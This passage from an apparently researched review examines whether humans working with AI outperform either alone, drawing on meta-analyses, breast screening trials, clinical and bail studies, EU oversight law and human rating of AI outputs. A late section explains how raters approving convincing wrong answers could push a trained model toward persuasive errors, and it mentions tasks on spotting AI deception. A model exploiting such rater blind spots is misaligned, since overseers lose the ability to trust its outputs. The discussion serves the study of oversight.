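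| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (not significant) | +0.52 | +1.07 |

The last column shows whether adding a person improves on the model alone. Across all the experiments, the estimate is positive but uncertain, and it combines two opposite results. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better alone and raised it a great deal (+2.20) where the person was better. The large gain is unsurprising because people already outperformed the model in those experiments.

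The results also varied widely around the averages. In 140 of the 315 effect sizes for decision accuracy, the person and the model together did better than either alone. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in synergy across all the effect sizes, so most of it came from real differences between the experiments.

### Why it matters who is better alone

One of the experiments, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), shows the difference clearly. People drawn from the same pool used the same interface and an AI system with the same accuracy on different tasks:

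| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The break-even ratio is 2.7 for both tasks because the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People lowered accuracy by 4 points on the hotel reviews, so they must have replaced at least 4 of every 73 right answers with wrong ones. They raised it by 17 points on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors.

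Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, and part of the difference would appear without that skill. A person who ignored the AI and erred independently of it would have a ratio of 55/45, or 1.2, on the hotel reviews and 81/19, or 4.3, on the birds, and only the second is above 2.7. But people would have scored 81% on the birds by ignoring the AI, and they scored 90%, so they must have known something about when to follow it.

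An organisation usually adopts a model because the model outperforms its staff. These results suggest that the organisation will often lose part of that advantage if the same staff make the final decision. They also suggest that a model somewhat worse than an expert can still be worth consulting.

### Decisions and creative work

About nine in ten effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a set of options or gave a number. The rest came from open-ended creation tasks, such as writing text. The gain of +0.19 on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decision tasks was statistically significant.

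Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks divide more naturally between people and AI than decision tasks do. A person can supply the idea for a picture or document while the AI system fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI system each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. This explanation is plausible, but 34 effect sizes are too few to test it well, and most of them predate the widespread use of generative AI.

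### Explanations, displayed confidence and feedback

Designers often add an explanation or a confidence score to the model's answer to improve a reviewer's decisions. In the pooled data, neither made a significant difference to synergy. It was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence scores and −0.29 without them.

Reviewers need to compare the model's likely accuracy with their own. A confidence score helps only with the first, and people often judge their own accuracy badly.

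Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as happened in an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, then an explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy to 49.8%, far below the 76% they had been told the AI achieved.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use this information. They went back to the 74 papers and found that only 10 included outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case (or, in a few conditions, only after every 30 cases). The typical experiment had one session of 30 cases and no practice.

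Feedback could help because people can compare their own record with the model's, and notice which kinds of explanation accompany its mistakes. Without it, a fluent explanation looks equally good whether the answer is right or wrong. The re-analysis found this pattern:

| Conditions | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, all conditions | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback, all conditions | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
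| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The loss from explanations without feedback is fairly clear. The gain from explanations with feedback is tentative, because its interval includes zero and the estimate relies on 24 effect sizes from four papers. When people received no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

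None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about these papers may explain the result. To check this, Berger and colleagues took the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded and added them to the analysis one at a time. The direction of the results did not change. They also examined three datasets that recorded every case in order, and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI system only when they had informative signals to learn from.

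Even good feedback takes time to work. With a 90% accurate model, a participant who judges 30 cases will see about three errors, too few to learn which kinds of cases the model gets wrong. In many jobs, feedback is also late or incomplete. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Could an ideal participant have done better?

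Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) offer a second reply in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They argue that researchers can blame a poor decision on human bias only if a participant who read everything correctly and reasoned perfectly could have found the best decision from the information the experiment provided. The best decision need not turn out well. Taking an umbrella can be sensible when rain is likely, even if the day stays dry.

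Hullman, Kale and Hartline reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support such conclusions.

They illustrate the problem with an imagined experiment on booking flights. Participants know that a model predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they lose the same amount for booking a delayed flight as for turning down a punctual one. Nobody tells them how common delays are. Suppose the model is right on 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay:

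| Share of all flights delayed | Delayed flights flagged, per 1,000 flights | Punctual flights flagged, per 1,000 flights | Chance that a flagged flight is delayed | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | Don't book |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | Book |

Even an ideal participant can't tell whether to follow the warning without knowing which row applies. If researchers count how often people wrongly followed the model and call that over-reliance, they may be measuring people's guesses about how common delays are.

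A confidence score could supply the missing information, but only if people know what it measures. Participants in the imagined experiment see "the model's confidence in its prediction". Hullman and colleagues point out that this could mean the model's accuracy on flights with these features, its accuracy when it predicts a delay, or both together. This ambiguity may help explain why displaying confidence has had so little effect.

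When participants have enough information, researchers can look for the source of their mistakes. People may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, combine their prior idea with the displayed information badly, or pick an option that doesn't match what they believe. Each mistake needs a different remedy. For instance, a clearer display would help with misreading but not with inattention.

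This criticism mainly affects the explanation for the losses. The combinations in the pooled experiments still scored below the better of the person or the model alone. But some participants may have lacked facts that an employer could easily provide, so the results are weak evidence that people are bound to use advice badly.

### Newer studies with language models

For a while the results seemed to be improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. By year of publication, synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, though neither of the last two figures differed significantly from zero.

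A much larger synthesis suggests that generative AI has not continued this trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the second effect to −0.20.

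The figure for synergy comes from 171 effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, because most experiments did not test the AI system alone. Without that test, an experiment can show that the system helps its users, but not whether people using the system do better than the system alone.

In the newer data, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, beating the person alone is the same as synergy, so the earlier gain of +0.46 may not hold for generative AI.

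Explanations were associated with greater augmentation in the newer data, but not in the earlier review. Language models' explanations may be more useful than the older kinds, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory. They made many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and the experiments that included explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

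AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, so the synthesis may contain errors that a conventional review would avoid. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. These checks are reassuring, but they are small, and both models could have made the same mistakes.

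Evidence from medicine is still sparse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians alone on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment, but this estimate came from two studies. In a new setting, the predicted effect ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always do better than the model.

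### What the pooled experiments leave out

The experiments in the 2024 review all ended before current models existed. The newer synthesis covers later work, but only peer-reviewed papers, and most of the models in them are probably older than those people use now. If a newer model is more accurate, the break-even ratio is higher, so a reviewer who improved the old model's results may make the new one's worse. A newer model might also give better explanations or make different kinds of error, so the net effect can't be predicted from an old average.

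In over 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 data, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Berger and colleagues coded only 2 of the 370 effect sizes as involving a system that acted unless a person vetoed it. All 370 came from laboratory or online experiments, and none of these experiments required people to do several tasks at once. The results therefore provide little evidence about supervising an agent while doing other work.

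Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance:

| Division of work | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists correct the features an AI system uses to assess patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| A model classifies some images and defers the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| An AI system drafts a summary and a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

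In the first two experiments, the person and the AI together beat an AI system that was better than the person alone, a result that was rare under the usual arrangement. The therapists contributed what they could observe about a patient instead of voting on the final assessment. The average for all three experiments was +0.22, but the interval was wide, from −0.42 to 0.87, because there were so few results. The newer synthesis also links dividing the work to better results for both augmentation and synergy, although this comparison is also exploratory.

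Average accuracy also counts every error as equally harmful. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an early draft of the 2024 review objected that organisations keep people involved in bail decisions or radiology because they worry about rare, serious errors, even when a model is better on average. The published review accepts that a person may be worth including if they prevent such errors, and recommends measures that account for how harmful each kind of error is.

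The break-even formula can also account for how much harm each kind of error does. If a model error does k times as much harm as a right answer the reviewer spoils, the break-even ratio is divided by k. For a model with 99% accuracy, the ratio falls from 99 to about 2 when k is 50. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the model's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers would then reduce total harm, even though accuracy would fall from 99% to about 94.5%.

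That calculation assumes the reviewer catches serious errors as often as ordinary ones, which short experiments can hardly test. If a model makes one serious error in every 1,000 cases, about 97% of participants who judge 30 cases will never see one. People also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so a reviewer may catch rare errors less reliably than their record on common ones suggests.

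## What has human review achieved in hospitals, courts and public offices?

Wrong answers in the pooled experiments harmed nobody. Fewer studies have measured human review where decisions affect real patients or defendants. The strongest come from breast screening, because biopsies and cancer registries later reveal most mistakes.

### Sorting mammograms between one and two readers

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could pick out the scans that need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women who were screened between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

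In the AI-supported group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which decided how many people read it:

- One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, about 92% of the total.
- Two radiologists read scans scoring 10, which made up 7.2%.
- The riskiest 1.2% also carried a flag. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

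Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the system could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists switched these marks on only after reading the scan without them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results, including interval cancers, which are found between screenings.

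| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings because most scans no longer had a second reader. In AJMC's *Change is Coming*, Gommers suggests that the time saved could shorten waits for patients.

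The score and the marks must have helped radiologists find the 76 additional cancers by changing where they looked, or how hard, because no scan had more readers than it would have had under double reading. Hernström and colleagues intended this change and used the prevalence effect to produce it. They wanted radiologists to know that cancer was more likely in high-scoring scans, so that they would miss less there, and less likely in low-scoring scans, so that they would raise fewer false alarms. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the score and how much from the marks.

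The radiologists also overruled the system often. Their instructions favoured recalling women whose scans carried the flag, but they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they recalled. Only about 82 women in the whole AI-supported group later had an interval cancer, so most of those 400 recalls would probably have been false alarms.

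The result for interval cancers is less impressive than the number of cancers found. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but prevented at most about 11 from appearing later. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been diagnosed during the follow-up. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers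 (early growths that often stay harmless) did not rise.

All 16 radiologists worked in one region of Sweden, with one make of scanner and one AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found about 20% more cancers with AI support. The figure for the whole trial was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the system, partly because they saw the results of further tests on the women they recalled. That would fit the evidence on outcome feedback, but chance could also explain some of the rise.

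### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

In PRAIM, a German study of a different AI system in everyday use, two radiologists still read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites. The team included researchers from Vara, the company that makes the system.

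The system tagged about 57% of scans as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these scans clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, so the scans were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used it for scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the scans according to who read them and whether the system had tagged them as normal. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, compared with 6.4 and 6.0 before it. Recalls were about the same in both groups. The team tested the correction in several ways, but the result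 still depends on it more than a randomised trial's result would.

Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts could account for most of the difference of 1 per 1,000. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a cancer.

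In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists also read 154,891 scans that the system had classified as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each scan. If both readers took that long, they spent about 3,400 hours on these scans, or roughly 170 hours for each cancer diagnosed.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the comparison group and 15% fewer recalls. A programme could use the saved time elsewhere, but the system alone would have cleared those 20 women.

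More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ (0.6 of the extra 1 per 1,000), and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, so the benefit to patients is less certain than in Sweden.

### Radiologists who received AI predictions

An accurate AI system doesn't always improve radiologists' work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists received the X-ray alone, the X-ray with AI predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The team compared their diagnoses with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had assessed the same patients.

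The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not bring those estimates closer to the experts' standard. Seeing clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the average distance from that standard by 4%.

The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. They shifted their judgements towards the AI's in both cases.

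Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. An invented example shows how the mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The AI gives a high probability of disease, which would multiply the odds by 6 if it were independent of the radiologist's reading. But the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, so its prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds by only 1.5.

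| How the radiologist treats the AI's prediction | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.25 | 20% |
| Allows for the shared shadow | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.38 | 27% |
| Treats it as independent | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Treats it as independent but gives it half weight | 0.25 × √6 = 0.61 | 38% |

The radiologist in the last row gives the AI's prediction too little weight, yet ends up further from the right answer than if they had ignored it. Under-weighting alone would still move the radiologist part of the way toward the right answer, so the harm comes from counting the shadow twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some diagnoses worse.

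Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should have either the radiologist or the AI decide most cases alone, and seldom show the radiologist the AI's predictions, which supports deferral over assistance. They measured performance against expert opinion, which can itself be wrong, but the results held under several alternative standards.

The Swedish radiologists may have gained more because their system marked places on the image to check, whereas a probability of 40% doesn't show a radiologist where to look. The Swedish radiologists also learned what happened to the women they recalled. Nobody has compared the two designs directly, and chest X-rays may differ from mammograms in other important ways.

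### Physicians with language models

The best-known early trial of physicians using a language model found almost no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

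The physicians were free to use the model as they liked, so this result may reflect how they used it in 2024 as much as whether they trusted it. Many readers took it to mean that the physicians had disregarded good advice.

Later trials found larger gains. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to care for patients in five written cases, with or without GPT-4. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) gives the published results. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

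*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians and a model diagnosed cases independently. The model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than clinicians working with it in either order, but a trial of 70 clinicians could have missed a real difference of a few points.

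In the later trials, the model alone did at least as well as the physicians using it, but the results no longer show a clear gap. None of the three trials found synergy. Written cases also suit a language model better than real patients do.

More recent results show that gains are not automatic. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a radiology experiment that compared physicians with and without a model's help. Accuracy was 5 points higher among those who saw the model's standard answer and 2.5 points higher among those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Neither gain was statistically significant, although the format of the advice made a large difference to accuracy. The trials that planted wrong advice show how much such help can also mislead people.

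The most direct evidence about patients comes from Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in 16 primary care facilities, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Expert reviewers judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it.

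After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The effect changed direction with the adjustment, so it is weak evidence of benefit. The trial found no sign that the model harmed patients. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and many patients with minor illnesses recover within two weeks even after a poor decision. The trial did not test the model alone, which would have been hard to justify with real patients.

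### Judges and risk scores

In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone until trial, and may see a score that predicts whether the person will miss court or commit a crime. It is much harder than in breast screening to tell whether the judge or the score was right, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

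Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 105 of them miss court or get arrested again. The other 300 stay in jail. If 60% of those 300 would have done the same, the judge detained 120 people needlessly. If only 30% would have, the judge detained 210 needlessly. The court's records would be the same in both cases. They also can't show how an algorithm would have done if it had released some of the people the judge detained.

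In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to compare bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and examined which of them the algorithm would have detained to match the stricter judges' detention rate. They estimated that following the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people. This assumes that lenient and strict judges saw similar cases.

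In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges with an algorithm in cases where the judges overruled its recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases. The other 10% did better, so at least some judges were using information that the algorithm lacked.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers varied whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk from a person's age and criminal history. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed early data on 1,891 cases. Seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. There were weak signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with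 high risk scores.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues then asked whether the assessment made decisions more accurate, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone without cash bail who then offended, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happens. Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 people:

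| Decision and outcome | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, no later offence | 595 | 610 |
| No cash bail, later offence | 105 | 90 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 300 |

Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number, N, of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. The judge demanded bail needlessly from N − 595 of them without the score and from N − 610 with it, which is 15 fewer whatever N is. The judge also released 15 fewer people who offended, so the score prevented 30 errors in this example.

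In the real trial, the assessment's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The assessment also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white people than for white people. A later version of the paper added a large language model, which also did worse than the judge.

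This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from New York, because the algorithms differ. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on a large set of cases, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a few facts. The judge in Wisconsin could also hear from lawyers. A court therefore can't tell from one algorithm's record whether its judges should follow a different one.

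Judges may also have aims that a risk score ignores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who had high scores because young people reoffend more. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, since a young person may be less to blame. A study that measures only the accuracy of predictions would count this leniency as an error.

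### Overseers of discriminatory recommendations

Governments often promise that an official will check an algorithm's recommendation before it affects anyone. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether such checks prevent discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair.

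Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still influenced those choices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The research team concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

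Discrimination is difficult to catch partly because it can be invisible in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 60% of qualified men and 50% of equally qualified women. Each rejection may look defensible to the reviewer, because every applicant has some weakness. The gap appears only when someone compares the recommendation rates for men and women. The participants were company employees, so the results are indirect evidence about benefit offices and other public bodies.

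Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) reports that they questioned fewer than one decision in 100, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors. The low rate therefore doesn't show that staff agreed with the algorithm.

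### Can a duty to review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and objects to them on two grounds. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting the algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because the promise of a human check reassures the public. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision is blamed instead of the agency that bought the system.

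Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the task at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review this justification before the agency adopts the system. He doesn't conclude that agencies should automate the decisions completely.

The breast screening results count against the strongest version of his first objection, since radiologists rejected most of the flags on the riskiest scans and kept false alarms from rising. But the results also support his remedy, because the Swedish team specified who would read which scans and what the readers would see, then tested the arrangement on over 100,000 women. Few public agencies have done anything comparable for their own reviewers.

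Others reply that accuracy is only one purpose of human review. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write that a person may be involved in an automated decision to correct errors, but also to give reasons, take responsibility, slow the process down, or treat the people affected with dignity. Someone refused a disability benefit may want an official who can hear facts the form had no space for, and whom a court can later question. Such an official could be worth having even if they change few decisions and get some of those wrong.

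This reply is convincing for appeals, where a person brings new information and the official has time to consider it. It is weaker for an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can end up blamed for its failures. An official without the time or authority to disagree can't provide accountability, though their signature may suggest otherwise. An agency should therefore decide what its reviewers are for and measure whether they do it. For appeals, it could record how long they take, whether people receive reasons they can challenge, and how often a successful appeal leads to a change in the system.

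### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and courts. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its context. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

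- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

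Compliance with the duty on automation bias is hard to test. A provider could formally meet the duty by putting a warning in the manual, but the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias. The requirements for authority and support may matter more. Staff like those in the Polish job centres would need enough time to examine a case and protection from supervisors who dislike overrides. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could comply without measuring what share they catch.

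These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

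## Can people improve on AI judgements of AI outputs?

Developers use human judgements of AI outputs to train models, test them and watch for harmful behaviour. In training, raters' mistakes also affect how the model later behaves. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, 35 are obviously wrong and 5 are wrong but convincing. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the convincing wrong ones. They judge about 86 of the 100 answers correctly, but they are more likely to approve a convincing wrong answer than a correct one, so training on their approval would push the model towards convincing wrong answers.

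The risk grows as outputs get longer and harder to check. Some researchers want to use AI to help people judge AI, an approach called amplified or scalable oversight. A developer could instead rely on an AI rater alone, but the rater may miss the same kinds of errors that the model makes. Adding people improves the judgements only if they catch errors that the AI rater misses and the developer can tell when to trust them over the rater.

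Three studies have measured whether people can improve on AI judgements of AI outputs. Rishub Jain helped lead all three, so they share methods and aren't fully independent.

### Showing raters evidence without a verdict

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, sending people the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The team then asked what help to give people on those sentences. The model's verdicts on them were right only 60.5% of the time, so its help could easily have made people less accurate.

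The team split a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the model's output. "Evidence" here means short word-for-word quotations from web pages, shown with the search results they came from.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the model's verdict was right | When the model's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
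| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% figure is calculated from the other numbers in its row. It shows why the fuller display didn't help overall. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the model was right, but they gave up many correct judgements when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance, while showing the verdict alone did not.

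Evidence was the only display that significantly raised accuracy. It helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when the model was wrong. One possible reason is that the model can find the right web page but misread it, in which case a person who sees only the quotation may still read it correctly.

Neither warnings nor money stopped raters from over-relying on the model. Raters saw warnings in several places in the interface that the model's output could mislead them. In a further test, the team offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the model got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

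To reach the final figure of 91.3%, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and took a majority vote on each sentence. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the earlier unaided votes. However, the new round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters had more practice as well as the evidence to help them.

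The third wave of the study suggests that practice mattered a great deal. By then, unaided raters averaged 74.1% on the 280 sentences, close to the 75.1% that individual raters had achieved with evidence. Routing with the votes of practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without evidence and 90.5% with it. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered practised raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display had not lowered beginners' average accuracy, so a developer who tested it on beginners might have kept using it as the raters improved.

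### The gap between possible and achieved gains

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing works beyond fact-checking. The researchers collected 1,886 questions on web research, long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and spotting deception by an AI assistant. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and 420 people answered without help from the researchers' AI system. The team left one set of factual questions out of the routing tests because the model got 98.3% of them right.

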